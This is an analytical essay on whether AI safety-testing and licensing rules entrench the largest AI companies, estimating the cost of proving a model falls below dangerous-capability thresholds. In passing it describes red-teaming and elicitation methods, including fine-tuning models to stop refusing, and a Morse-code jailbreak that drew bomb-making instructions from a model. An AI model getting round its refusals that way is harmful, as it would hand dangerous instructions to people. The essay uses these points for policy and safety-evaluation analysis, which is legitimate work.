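# Do Testing Burdens on AI Developers Entrench the Largest Companies?

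## The argument and the terms it uses

Since 2023, some lawmakers, researchers and AI companies have proposed requiring developers to test powerful AI models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. The strictest proposals would bar release unless the developer shows that the model lacks those abilities. Critics reply that only the largest companies can afford to show this, so a rule meant to protect the public would also protect those companies from competition by startups, universities and volunteer projects. An incumbent is a company already among the leaders when a rule takes effect. Entrenchment is a lasting gain in an incumbent's position because the rule keeps rivals out, keeps them small or delays them.

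The proposals have had prominent backers. *Certified Safe* (2024), a study of how a licensing regime might work, records that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Jason Matheny of the research institute RAND spoke in favour of licensing before the US Senate. In July 2026 Anthropic, another leading AI company, called for required safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, including open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Quartz (2026) reported that the proposal would exempt less capable models from startups and academia. People disagree about why AI companies ask for such rules, but much of the argument can be assessed without settling that.

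### What a test can and cannot show

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability that triggers extra duties or a ban on release. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 had a fairly concrete one. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) lists among the bill's "hazardous capabilities" enabling a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties, and enabling cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that do at least $500 million of damage. The ability counted only if the harm would have been significantly harder to cause without the model. A model that does not reach the threshold has below-threshold status, and the dispute is about what it takes to establish that a model has this status.

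Testers look for an ability by trying to draw it out, a process called elicitation. One developer's safety policy lists the usual techniques: careful prompting, fine-tuning (further training on new data) and giving the model tools. These are meant to get past refusals and avoid underestimating what the model can do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review that scores such policies, gave the policy only half marks for elicitation because it never showed that testers would try as hard as someone who wanted to misuse the model.

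If a model produces a working attack once, it has the ability. If it fails, either the model cannot do it or the testers did not ask in the right way. The second explanation is called under-elicitation, and it is common. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, cites a finding by the testing organisation Apollo Research that models which fail when given a bare question and no tools often succeed under better elicitation. On this view, a capability claim that omits how the testers elicited the ability is a claim about one testing set-up.

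It takes many failed attempts to show that a model's success rate at a task is low. If the model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1 per cent and *n* at 300, that chance is about 5 per cent. Three hundred straight failures therefore rule out, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, only success rates above about 1 per cent. They are compatible with a rate of half a per cent, at which an attacker with a thousand tries could expect five successes. The bound also holds only for the prompts and tools the testers used, so repeating a test with a weak set-up does not show how the model would perform with a stronger one.

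*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. It gives the example of a system that consistently provided bomb-building instructions when asked in Morse code, which researchers discovered only after release. No developer, large or small, can therefore strictly prove that a capability is absent. A workable law has to ask for less, and SB 1047 required the developer only to "reasonably exclude" a hazardous capability, with a margin for safety and an allowance for what later modification might add. Most of the cost of complying depends on how much work "reasonably" requires.

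### Who loses when the test is inconclusive

A burden of proof is a rule about who must produce the evidence and who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose a startup tests whether its model can help someone work with dangerous pathogens. The model gives some useful answers and some bad ones, and two qualified experts who read the transcripts disagree about whether it would have crossed the threshold with better tools. Given the same model and the same test, the startup must hold the model back if the developer carries the burden, but may release it if the regulator does.

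Licensing is the usual way to put the burden on the developer. Two of its advocates, quoted in *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024), describe it as making an activity unlawful until the applicant proves otherwise. The burden is put on developers because they hold the model, the computing power to test it at length and the knowledge of how they trained it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that it is more efficient to make developers identify adequate safety practices because regulators have much less of this information.

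The testing burden is the money, staff, computing power and time that a developer has to spend on testing. It depends heavily on how the law treats doubt. If the law favors the developer when the evidence is evenly balanced, the developer can stop testing early, but if the law goes against it, the developer has a reason to keep testing until the doubt is gone.

### Four strengths of demand

"Mandatory testing" can mean several things, and critics and defenders often have different ones in mind. Ranked from weakest to strongest, a law can make these demands:

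| Demand | What the developer must do | What follows an inconclusive test |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety policy | State which dangers it tests for and how it would respond | Nothing, unless the developer breaks its own policy |
| Report tests | Give results to a regulator or the public | The report records the doubt and the release goes ahead |
| Undergo an audit | Open its methods and records to an outsider | The auditor may criticise the testing; the release goes ahead unless the law adds a condition |
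| Prove below-threshold status before release | Produce evidence that meets a stated standard | The model stays unreleased |

The transparency part of Anthropic's June policy framework (Anthropic, 2026) belongs in the first two rows. It calls for developers to provide a published safety framework, summaries of tests, a system card (a document describing the model and its tests) with each major release, and regular risk reports. President Biden's 2023 executive order belongs in the second row because it required developers to report certain results to the government but did not make release depend on them.

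The last row, approval regulation, needs the most careful definition. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines it as a regime in which a regulator requires a firm to test before it takes some further step, such as releasing a product, and then uses the resulting data to decide whether the firm may take all or part of that step. The paper's model is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a new medicine may be sold in the United States. The regulator's power to refuse, which the paper calls a veto, distinguishes approval regulation from audits and disclosure. The veto also gives the firm an incentive to test more than it otherwise would, since the regulator's bar is likely to be higher than the firm's own. According to the paper, most of the cost comes from those experiments and very little from the official decision at the end.

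SB 1047 shows that a law can call for proof of safety without being approval regulation. Under the March 2024 version, the developer made the safety determination itself and certified it under penalty of perjury, and no agency had to give permission. A developer that could not make the determination could still release its model if it put safeguards in place and no unreasonable risk remained. Proof was largely a way to avoid heavier duties. The campaign page *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* presented this exemption as an advantage, saying that a developer could publish even a covered model once tests reasonably showed that it lacked the hazardous capabilities. When legislators later removed the exemption, the essay *Thoughts on SB 1047* objected that the change made the bill more costly without improving safety. The governor vetoed the bill that year.

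So a chance to prove below-threshold status can make a law less burdensome, if a developer that fails only has to carry on with other duties. A small developer loses most when it needs proof before it can release a model. Under a reporting rule it can publish thin results and go ahead, but under approval regulation thin results amount to a refusal. The entrenchment argument is strongest for approval regulation and weakens with each step back up the table.

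### The argument in five premises

Set out in full, the case against a requirement of proof runs as follows.

1. Proof of below-threshold status is expensive.
2. Its cost does not shrink with the size of the developer.
3. Small developers can neither pay the cost nor avoid it.
4. They therefore leave the field, stay small or release late, and competition suffers.
5. The loss would be smaller under some other rule, and what the testing buys does not outweigh it.

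If the first two premises are both true, they establish only that a small developer spends a larger share of its budget on testing than a large one does. This is far from showing that testing burdens entrench the largest companies, since many industries with fixed costs also have small firms.

The third premise claims more than it seems to, because it includes the words "nor avoid it". A developer avoids the cost if the law exempts it, if somebody else pays, or if it may rely on tests already done on a similar model. It is also unclear who the small developers are. SB 1047 applied only to models trained with a very large amount of computation (or models of comparable ability), and a developer that can pay for that much computation is not a small startup. A critic has to show that some developers can afford to build a model near the threshold but can't afford to test it.

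The fourth premise needs a comparison with a world without the rule. Carpenter and Ezell see reasons to expect that the rising cost of training will leave a small number of dominant firms in any case. If so, a testing rule would make little difference to competition. But they also describe a possible future in which better algorithms make training cheaper, cheap modifications make existing models stronger, and many smaller organisations start producing capable models. They think these organisations are less likely to have the resources for rigorous compliance. On their account, the rule would be most restrictive in the future where competition had the best prospects, which seems to be the version of premise 4 most worth worrying about.

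Someone can accept the first four premises and still reject the fifth. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) explains that competitive pressure may lead developers to neglect safety research and rush dangerous capabilities, in which case a single responsible developer would be better than a race. Some safety researchers add that a few developers are easier to monitor than many. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval regulation in general may work only in industries with few firms, though they acknowledge that this is unproven. People who reason this way see having fewer competitors as part of the benefit. Critics think concentration itself makes AI more dangerous, and knowing how much a test costs would not settle that disagreement.

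### Howard and Ng

The best-known early statement of the argument came from Jeremy Howard, a machine-learning researcher and co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai. He was responding to *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a white paper that discussed licences for the highest-risk models. A company would receive a licence to deploy a model if it showed that it met a set of safety standards. The paper suggested that licences to develop models might be a useful addition.

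Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, called licensing "a potent centralization force". He argued that new entrants would need permission before building anything as good as the best existing model, which would make it even harder to compete with entrenched players. He also warned that giving a licensing board the final say would open a path to regulatory capture. He did not estimate what testing would cost. His deeper worry was that a few companies would hold the full models while everyone else had only a restricted service. He thought this would make society less safe, partly because it creates a single point of failure, and he wanted governments to regulate the uses of AI rather than its development. The essay therefore mainly concerns premises 4 and 5 and does not address the first two.

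Andrew Ng, who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, added a claim about motive. He told an Australian newspaper in October 2023 that licensing "would crush innovation" and that some large technology companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2023). He repeated the charge the following month in his letter *Keep Open Source Free!* (2023). Ng came closer to premises 2 and 3 in a passage that Jaokar reproduces in *Regulatory Capture*. He wrote that rules that apply above a fixed amount of training computation will in time reach small companies "without the compliance capabilities of big tech", because computing power keeps getting cheaper.

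Ng has since softened his position slightly. In *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk*, a 2026 letter, he granted that Anthropic's model Mythos, which finds weaknesses in software, posed a legitimate risk, and he called a voluntary arrangement for sharing models with the US government reasonable. He still warned against lobbying for regulatory capture, and gave as a comparison the many American states that require hundreds of hours of training to braid hair for money. That requirement is a good example of a barrier far out of proportion to the risk, so the comparison is useful only for cases where the risk is small.

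### Four claims that often run together

Statements like these tend to mix four different accusations, and each needs its own evidence.

A cost disadvantage means that compliance uses a larger share of a small developer's resources than of a large one's. Budgets can show this. Entrenchment also requires that rivals be absent, smaller or later to enter the market than they would otherwise have been, and that this effect last. Showing entrenchment takes evidence about the market over several years and some idea of what would have happened without the rule.

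Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry shapes how a rule is made or enforced, for its own benefit and against the public interest. The classic source is the economist George Stigler, whom Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, quotes as saying that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry". Capture need not produce strict rules. Jaokar defines it as letting corporations write *lax* rules that harm the public, which fits oddly with the passage in the same article where Ng complains of rules too heavy for small firms. An industry that persuades a legislature not to require testing has also captured it, perhaps without entrenching any company.

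A cartel is an agreement among competitors to stop competing in some respect, for example by fixing prices. Without such an agreement, three companies that all gain from the same testing rule are not a cartel, and they could go on competing for every customer.

Lobbying for a rule doesn't prove that it entrenches large companies, and good intentions don't prove that it doesn't, though critics and defenders often argue as if they did. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* objected in November 2023 that "Not every safety rule represents 'regulatory capture'". That is true, but a rule that no company captured can still keep competitors out.

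A testing requirement could favor an incumbent even if nobody intended it to. For example, a regulator that cares only about safety, and that no company has ever lobbied, might set one test for everyone. An incumbent that already employs a testing team might pass within a month, while a startup that has to hire one might wait most of a year for its result and lose its investors in the meantime.

Real cases are messier, as Dickinson's account of California's Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 shows. Legislators passed the act in a hurry to head off a ballot initiative that a wealthy property developer was funding. The state attorney general's assessment of the act's regulations projected that small firms would bear a disproportionate share of the costs. Dickinson allows that all this could have happened without anyone acting in bad faith. But technology lobbyists helped soften the text, and he presents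 the episode as a warning about capture, so it is not a clear example of an accident. His claim that the costs would drive out smaller competitors is also a forecast, not a count of firms that left.

Approval regulation can also entrench established firms through reputation. Carpenter and Ezell observe that a drug company whose conduct has impressed the regulator can improve its chance of approval and shorten its expected wait, but a newcomer has no such record. An official can properly give some weight to a firm's record, and doing so still favors the firms that arrived first. Carpenter had studied this kind of regime for two decades. He called a 2004 model of product approval "Protection without Capture", and in 2010 he and several colleagues published a study of early-entrant protection in the FDA's drug reviews.

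## What it costs to show that a model is below a threshold

According to premise 1, proof of below-threshold status is expensive. Published figures for testing AI models run from less than a dollar for a single run to at least a billion dollars for a five-year programme, mostly because they are prices for different things. A developer that wants to show that its model falls below a threshold may have to pay for:

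- runs of the model on test tasks
- engineers who work on elicitation
- further training, so that the model stops refusing or gets better at the skill in question
- people who attempt a task with and without the model's help, for comparison
- specialists who write the tasks and judge the results
- secure laboratories and computers
- outside auditors
- delay to the release

The first item has the best public prices, though it isn't always the largest.

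### Runs on general benchmarks

The EvalEval Coalition, a group that promotes a shared format for test results, gathered many of these prices in *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). One comes from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026), for which Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues spent about $40,000 testing agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser. The money paid for 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for scoring models), at an average of less than $2 per run. A full evaluation on one of the nine benchmarks cost from $7.80 to $2,829, depending on the model and the software around it.

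Most of that money bought only one run per task, so the results are noisy. Repeating everything eight times would bring the bill to about $320,000. The EvalEval article illustrates the need for repeats with a customer-service benchmark on which performance fell from 60 per cent on a single run to 25 per cent when the agent had to succeed on all eight. A company selling such an agent needs repeats to find out whether it succeeds every time, whereas someone testing for danger needs them to find out whether the model ever succeeds, because even one success in eight would be bad news.

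PaperBench, a harder benchmark, requires an agent to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Each attempt at a paper uses about $400 of model time, and one evaluation of an agent costs about $9,500, including grading.

Testers can drastically shorten some of these evaluations. In static tests, where the model answers fixed questions, researchers have cut computation by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked the models in nearly the same order. For agent tests the factor is only 2 to 3.5, and the EvalEval article reports no general way to cut computation for tests in which the agent has to train a model. Even the reduction for agent tests would be hard to achieve when testers need to show that a model is below a threshold, because it comes from keeping only the tasks that past agents solved 30 to 70 per cent of the time. This method drops the tasks that models have almost never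 solved, which are often the most important ones in a danger test.

All of these are general capability benchmarks, not danger tests. Kapoor and colleagues covered coding, web navigation, science and customer service, and left cybersecurity for later. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* explains that a benchmark usually measures whether a model can perform a task, while a danger test has to establish how that performance changes a credible route to harm. The $40,000 is therefore a rough guide to what agent runs cost, but it is little help in estimating the cost of clearing a model under a safety law.

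### Runs on cyber danger tests

Testers can carry out an entire cyberattack on computers, without a laboratory, so real prices are available. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) worked with the testing company Irregular on private sets of cyber tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that a run limited to 50 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's runs averaged under $1 on easier challenges and up to $20 on most hard ones, with a few approaching $100.

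Some tests are cheaper. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports a series of contests in which two AI teams attacked and defended computers. The example contests it lists each lasted 15 minutes or less, and the whole series cost $194.21.

A single run of a test for dangerous cyber capabilities is therefore cheap, even for a startup. AISI says this too, but adds that testing becomes expensive because reliably estimating the most a model can do takes many tasks, each repeated several times.

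### The price of 299 failures

A developer needs more repeats to demonstrate a lower success rate. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a model succeeds less than 1 per cent of the time, the model must fail 299 times in a row, since 299 is the smallest *n* for which 0.99ⁿ is no more than 0.05.

This is more than testers usually do. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* says that evaluators typically run a test a few dozen or a hundred times. A hundred straight failures rule out only success rates above about 3 per cent.

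The table below gives the cost of 299 runs at three rates. The first is close to the AISI average, and the second is close to the cost of one of Irregular's more expensive challenges. The third is the cost of a PaperBench attempt, used as an example of a long and demanding task. The last column assumes the developer does all 299 runs under each of three elicitation set-ups, for example with three different sets of tools.

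| Price of one run | One task | 20 tasks | 20 tasks, three set-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $3,000 | $60,000 | $180,000 |
| $40 | $12,000 | $240,000 | $720,000 |
| $400 | $120,000 | $2.4 million | $7.2 million |

The $7.2 million is a calculated figure, and no developer has reported paying it for a danger test. At the prices AISI paid, the same design costs a fortieth as much. A critic who uses the larger figure has to argue that dangerous tasks will come to resemble PaperBench, where an agent works for half a day at a time. That could happen as models attempt longer attacks, but prices for cyber tests so far are much closer to those in the top row.

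There is also a good argument that the 1 per cent standard is too lax. Irregular proposes measuring danger by the expected cost per success, the total spent on all attempts divided by the number of successes. In one of its challenges, a model exploited a misused encryption scheme in only 1.7 per cent of runs. At $3.81 a run, each success cost about $224, which many criminals could afford. Irregular thinks testers should treat such a challenge as practically solved.

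This measure gives a simple rule for the cost of testing. Suppose a run costs *c* dollars and the regulator wants confidence that a success would cost an attacker at least *D* dollars. The developer then has to show a success rate below *c*/*D*. Ruling out a small rate *p* at 95 per cent confidence takes about 3/*p* runs with no successes, so the developer needs about 3*D*/*c* runs, which cost about 3*D* dollars in total whatever the price of a run. To show that an attacker would have to spend at least $1,000 per success, the developer must spend about $3,000 on the task without a success. If the concern is a well-funded group that would spend $100,000, the developer must spend about $300,000 per task. The total cost therefore depends heavily on which attackers the law is meant to stop.

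### What the failures leave out

These calculations apply only to the elicitation that the testers tried. In AISI's tests, the models solved about 8 per cent of the tasks only after the testers raised the token limit from 10 million to 50 million. A developer that stopped at 10 million could have run one of those tasks 299 times, recorded 299 failures and reported a success rate below 1 per cent. That figure would have been wrong for an attacker who used 50 million tokens, even though the statistics were correct for the 10-million-token limit.

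Raising the limit is expensive in its own way. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same amount to the success rate, so steady gains need exponentially growing budgets. It warns that a model with a 5 per cent success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30 per cent at 50 million. (AISI tested only cyber tasks, and it notes that some software tasks may not behave this way.)

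Spending more doesn't guarantee better elicitation. The EvalEval article compares two agents on the same web-browsing benchmark. One cost $1,577 and got 40 per cent of the tasks right, while the other cost $171 and got 42 per cent. A regulator therefore can't rely on a minimum budget to ensure that a developer has tried hard enough. It needs someone who can judge the quality of the work, and the developer needs engineers who can do it well.

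Some of that work involves changing the model. A developer's safety policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* calls for tests on a version that almost never refuses for safety reasons, which may mean making a separate variant. If the developer plans to publish the weights, the policy also calls for further training. It still treats any one round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". The costs of this work are hard to find. Irregular complains that published evaluations rarely give them, and wants testers who report an unsolved task to state what they spent on running the model and on helping it. Failure after spending $10,000 is much better evidence that a model can't do a task than failure after spending $2.

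Even the richest companies have not always been able to show that their models are below a threshold. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI could not rule out harmful biological, cyber or chemical abilities in their models through their own evaluations in 2025. The companies could release the models anyway, because no rule required them to rule out these abilities first. Under a strict burden of proof, their budgets would not have been enough, and they would have needed another way to qualify for release, such as showing that their safeguards worked.

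### When the test needs people

A model's biological danger is harder to test than its cyber danger because someone has to do laboratory work. A model may answer questions about viruses better than most virologists and still be little help to a beginner who can't keep cells alive. Uplift is the increase in what people can do with a model's help, and the direct way to measure it is a randomized trial.

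*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 could use only the internet, and the other 77 people could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a laboratory equipped for moderately hazardous biological work. They attempted five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. They got no instructions on method, and the people judging the results did not know who had used a model.

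Four of the 77 people with access to AI models completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), against five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, notes in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants could swing the result. The researchers therefore pooled the data from all five tasks in a statistical model chosen after the trial. They estimated that access to the AI models multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

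So the data are compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances by a quarter and with AI more than doubling them. If a law had set its threshold at a doubling, this trial could not have shown whether the models were above or below it. A developer that carried the burden of proof would have had to hold its model back or run a bigger trial.

Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to finish the core tasks. At the completion rate they saw in the internet group, they calculated that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard approximation, raising that chance to 80 per cent would take roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as they had.

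The trial was still useful for revising estimates of the risk. The pooled estimate makes very large effects unlikely, and many experts had expected more uplift. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk converged noticeably after they saw the results and one another's forecasts. The trial would have been much less useful to a developer that had to prove a specific claim before release.

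The study also has an elicitation problem, because 40 per cent of participants with AI access never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failing experiment is an obvious thing to show a model. Better-trained users might have got more out of the same systems, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst case. The models also date from mid-2025, so the result doesn't show that today's models are below the threshold.

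### Money, staff and time

The trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and had a researcher on the project. METR compares this with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test, a biology benchmark developed by the nonprofit SecureBio, and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark. These sums aren't fully comparable, because whoever creates a benchmark pays the specialists who write and check its questions, and after that a developer pays only to run it. But METR points out that most benchmarks now become too easy for models within months, so somebody has to keep paying for new ones.

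METR's researcher argues that money is less of an obstacle than people assume. Setting up the trial took four people more than a year, including piloting the tasks, getting ethical approval and recruiting participants. Few people can run such a study well. Trials of whether AI helps teams of experts design new weapons would be even harder, because experts are harder to recruit, success is harder to define and the work needs closer oversight. This matters for premise 1, since a startup with $2 million might still find nobody to run the trial.

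Most of the trial's costs were fixed. Once the participants are in the laboratory, adding another model for them to use is straightforward, which makes sharing a trial attractive to developers.

Delay may be the hardest part for companies to handle. METR says that companies typically have a few days or weeks between finishing a model's training and their planned release. The laboratory sessions alone took eight weeks, and four new frontier models came out during that time. If every release had to wait for its own trial, some models would be out of date before they went on sale. METR's researcher is sympathetic to the view that a trial for every release would be infeasible, and proposes large trials perhaps twice a year to check whether the quicker benchmarks can be trusted. That works only if a company can tighten its safeguards after release, which it cannot do once it has published the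 weights.

### Outside auditors and the billion-dollar figure

A law might also require someone other than the developer to do the testing. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observe that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information about it and little time, which can make the tests less rigorous. Giving them more of each would improve the evidence, but it would also take more of the developer's staff time and add to the delay.

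In September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for outside evaluation. This is the largest published sum for such work, and it averages at least $200 million a year for each company.

The money covers far more than showing that a model is below a threshold. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, is to attack the models to find flaws, test their safeguards and assess their alignment (roughly, whether they behave as their developers intend). The evaluators are to work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's, so they can watch models during training, follow decisions about releasing them and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. The spending also isn't all for Anthropic's models. The Tribune's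 *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that the deal is non-exclusive, so Accenture may do the same work for other developers.

No law requires any of this. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* traces the agreement to a pledge that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made in an essay six days earlier. The sum is what two large companies expect to invest, so it should not be quoted as the cost of complying with a testing rule. But if a law requires "reasonable" testing and regulators judge what is reasonable by what the leading companies do, heavy voluntary spending could later raise the standard, and with it the cost of compliance, for everyone else.

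Requiring evaluators to be independent could also add to the cost. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for now, although it says funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter calling for embedded evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies. A law with that condition would make the audits more trustworthy but exclude some of the large firms best able to supply them.

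### Cost rises near the threshold

Most AI models can be shown to be below a threshold without a laboratory study of 153 people. If a model cannot answer basic questions about growing viruses, a static test is usually enough to show that it would be a poor guide to making one. The EvalEval article puts the price of running one commercial model through a large set of such tests in 2022 at between $85 and $10,926. Shortened versions cost less and preserve the ranking of models, which is often enough to show that a model is far weaker than the ones that cause concern.

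METR explains that while models did worse than experts on biology benchmarks, companies could use those scores to help rule out biological danger. Then OpenAI's o3 model, released in 2025, beat 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. As the trial showed, a high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, but it is no longer evidence that the model is safe. A developer whose model outscores experts has to move from a cheap benchmark to something like a $1.9 million trial.

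Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from an association of leading AI companies, builds on the same idea. It discusses how to identify which training runs warrant more extensive evaluation and how to spot early warnings of new abilities. A screening test can still miss an ability if the elicitation is poor, so the developer needs to leave a margin below the threshold, but a weak model can stay under the threshold even with a wide margin.

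Developers also need more runs when a model's true success rate is close to the threshold. Suppose the threshold is again a 1 per cent success rate, tested at 95 per cent confidence. A model that never succeeds will pass after 299 runs. A model that succeeds once in a thousand tries is also well below the threshold, but it has about a one in four chance of succeeding at least once in 299 runs and so failing the test. To allow for one success, the developer needs 473 runs. The number of runs grows very quickly as the true rate approaches 1 per cent. The table gives the approximate number needed for at least an 80 per cent chance of passing on a single task.

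| True success rate | Runs needed | Cost at $10 a run | Cost at $400 a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | $3,000 | $120,000 |
| 0.1 per cent | 473 | $4,700 | $190,000 |
| 0.5 per cent | about 1,900 | $19,000 | $760,000 |
| 0.8 per cent | about 14,000 | $140,000 | $5.6 million |

All four models are below the threshold, but showing this costs more than forty times as much for the last as for the first. Premise 1 therefore holds for models near a threshold but mostly not for weak ones. This narrows the entrenchment argument considerably, because most small developers would pay little under a rule with a cheap screening stage.

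The number of developers near the threshold may grow, however. Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, estimated that thorough evaluation of new capabilities might cost millions of dollars a year, while the price of running a model at a given level of performance was falling 9-fold to 900-fold a year. If that continues, running the model in a danger test will get cheaper too, at least for a fixed level of ability. The costs of the laboratory, participants and experts will not fall nearly as fast. A developer that reaches today's frontier two years from now might spend very little on computing but about as much on a human trial as one would cost today.

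## Why a fixed cost weighs more on a small developer

A fixed cost stays the same however much a company sells, while a variable cost rises with each sale. For an AI company, the computing power used to answer customers' questions is a variable cost. A danger test is mostly a fixed cost, because the runs and the laboratory trial cost the same whether the model later has a thousand users or a hundred million. Hviid and Olczak (2015) observe in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* that the costs of complying with regulation typically do not depend on output.

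Premise 2 is that the cost of proof is no lower for a smaller developer. For two developers with identical models and the same legal standard, this is nearly true by definition, since a model's ability to help someone grow a virus doesn't depend on how many people its developer employs. In practice the costs will often differ, because weak models are cheap to clear and small developers tend to have weaker models. A law can also make the cost depend on size. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes safety requirements for the models that AI companies use internally, with more testing time, money and audits for systems that combine heavy training computation, autonomy and wide reach. The companies with the largest footprint would face the heaviest requirements, and small and open-source projects would be exempt from heavy compliance. Premise 2 therefore applies to laws that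 set one standard of proof for everyone.

### When a test keeps a developer out

A developer enters a market only if the profit it expects before paying for testing exceeds the cost of the test. For example, a startup might expect to earn $15 million after running costs from a model that costs $10 million to build. Its expected profit before testing is $5 million, so it goes ahead if the test costs $180,000 and gives up if the test costs $7.2 million.

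This assumes that the model is certain to pass. If the chance of passing is *q* and a model that fails earns nothing, the condition becomes *qV* > *K* + *T*. If the same startup has a 60 per cent chance of passing, its expected earnings fall to $9 million, less than the cost of building the model, so it would stay out even with the $180,000 test. Under a strict burden of proof, the risk of an inconclusive result can discourage entry more than the cost of the test does.

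A test is less likely to stop the startup once it has built its model. It can't recover the $10 million by then, so it will pay for any test that costs less than the $9 million it still expects to earn, even the $7.2 million one. A testing rule that companies expect mostly stops projects that nobody has started, and those are very hard to count.

The condition does not depend on the developer's size. In principle, a tiny company with an expected profit of $30 million could borrow $7.2 million for a test and repay it from sales. Size matters because the developer has to pay for the test before it has any sales, and lenders and investors may not believe its forecast. A university group may have no profit to set against the cost, however useful its model is to others.

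### The same bill for four developers

The table applies two testing costs to four hypothetical developers. Both costs cover 20 tasks under three elicitation set-ups and differ only in the price per run.

| Developer | Resources | Share taken by a $7.2 million bill | Share taken by a $180,000 bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large company | $50 billion revenue | 0.014 per cent | 0.0004 per cent |
| Medium company | $500 million revenue | 1.4 per cent | 0.04 per cent |
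| Startup | $20 million budget | 36 per cent | 0.9 per cent |
| University group | $1 million budget | 720 per cent | 18 per cent |

At either price, the startup spends 2,500 times as large a share of its resources as the large company does. The startup is therefore at a disadvantage however cheap the test is, but whether that matters depends on the price. A startup can afford to spend 0.9 per cent of its resources, which is less than it might spend on lawyers, but 36 per cent would probably mean giving up the product or finding new investors. The university group can't pay the larger bill, and the smaller one would cost it about as much as a researcher.

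### What firms of different sizes actually spend

In the invented example the burden falls steadily as developers grow, but real compliance spending in the United States follows a different pattern. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) estimates the share of each firm's wage bill spent on regulation-related tasks between 2002 and 2014. It combines ratings of how closely 19,636 job tasks relate to regulation with a government survey of about 1.2 million workplaces. The average share was 1.34 per cent on the most conservative definition and 3.33 per cent on a broad one that includes tax work.

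The share rose with firm size up to about 500 employees and then fell. Firms of around that size spent a share about 47 per cent higher than the smallest firms and 18 per cent higher than the largest, so the largest firms spent a somewhat larger share than the smallest.

Trebbi and colleagues attribute the fall in the share above 500 employees partly to fixed costs. Large firms can afford specialists who handle compliance for the whole company, and their use almost triples between firms of 50 employees and firms of 5,000. Below 500 employees, the share rises with firm size because many American rules exempt small firms or ask less of them. The researchers also checked whether the pattern arose because inspectors give small firms less attention, and found no evidence that it did.

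This is evidence that the smallest firm does not always carry the heaviest load. It offers little reassurance about a testing law without exemptions, though, because the smallest firms in the data spent so little in large part because they were exempt. With an exemption, the heaviest load might fall on a developer that has just outgrown it and still has few products over which to spread the cost. The EU has tried to ease this problem in its AI law. The changes listed by the European Commission include extending some simplified procedures, such as simpler technical documentation, from small firms to "small mid cap" companies.

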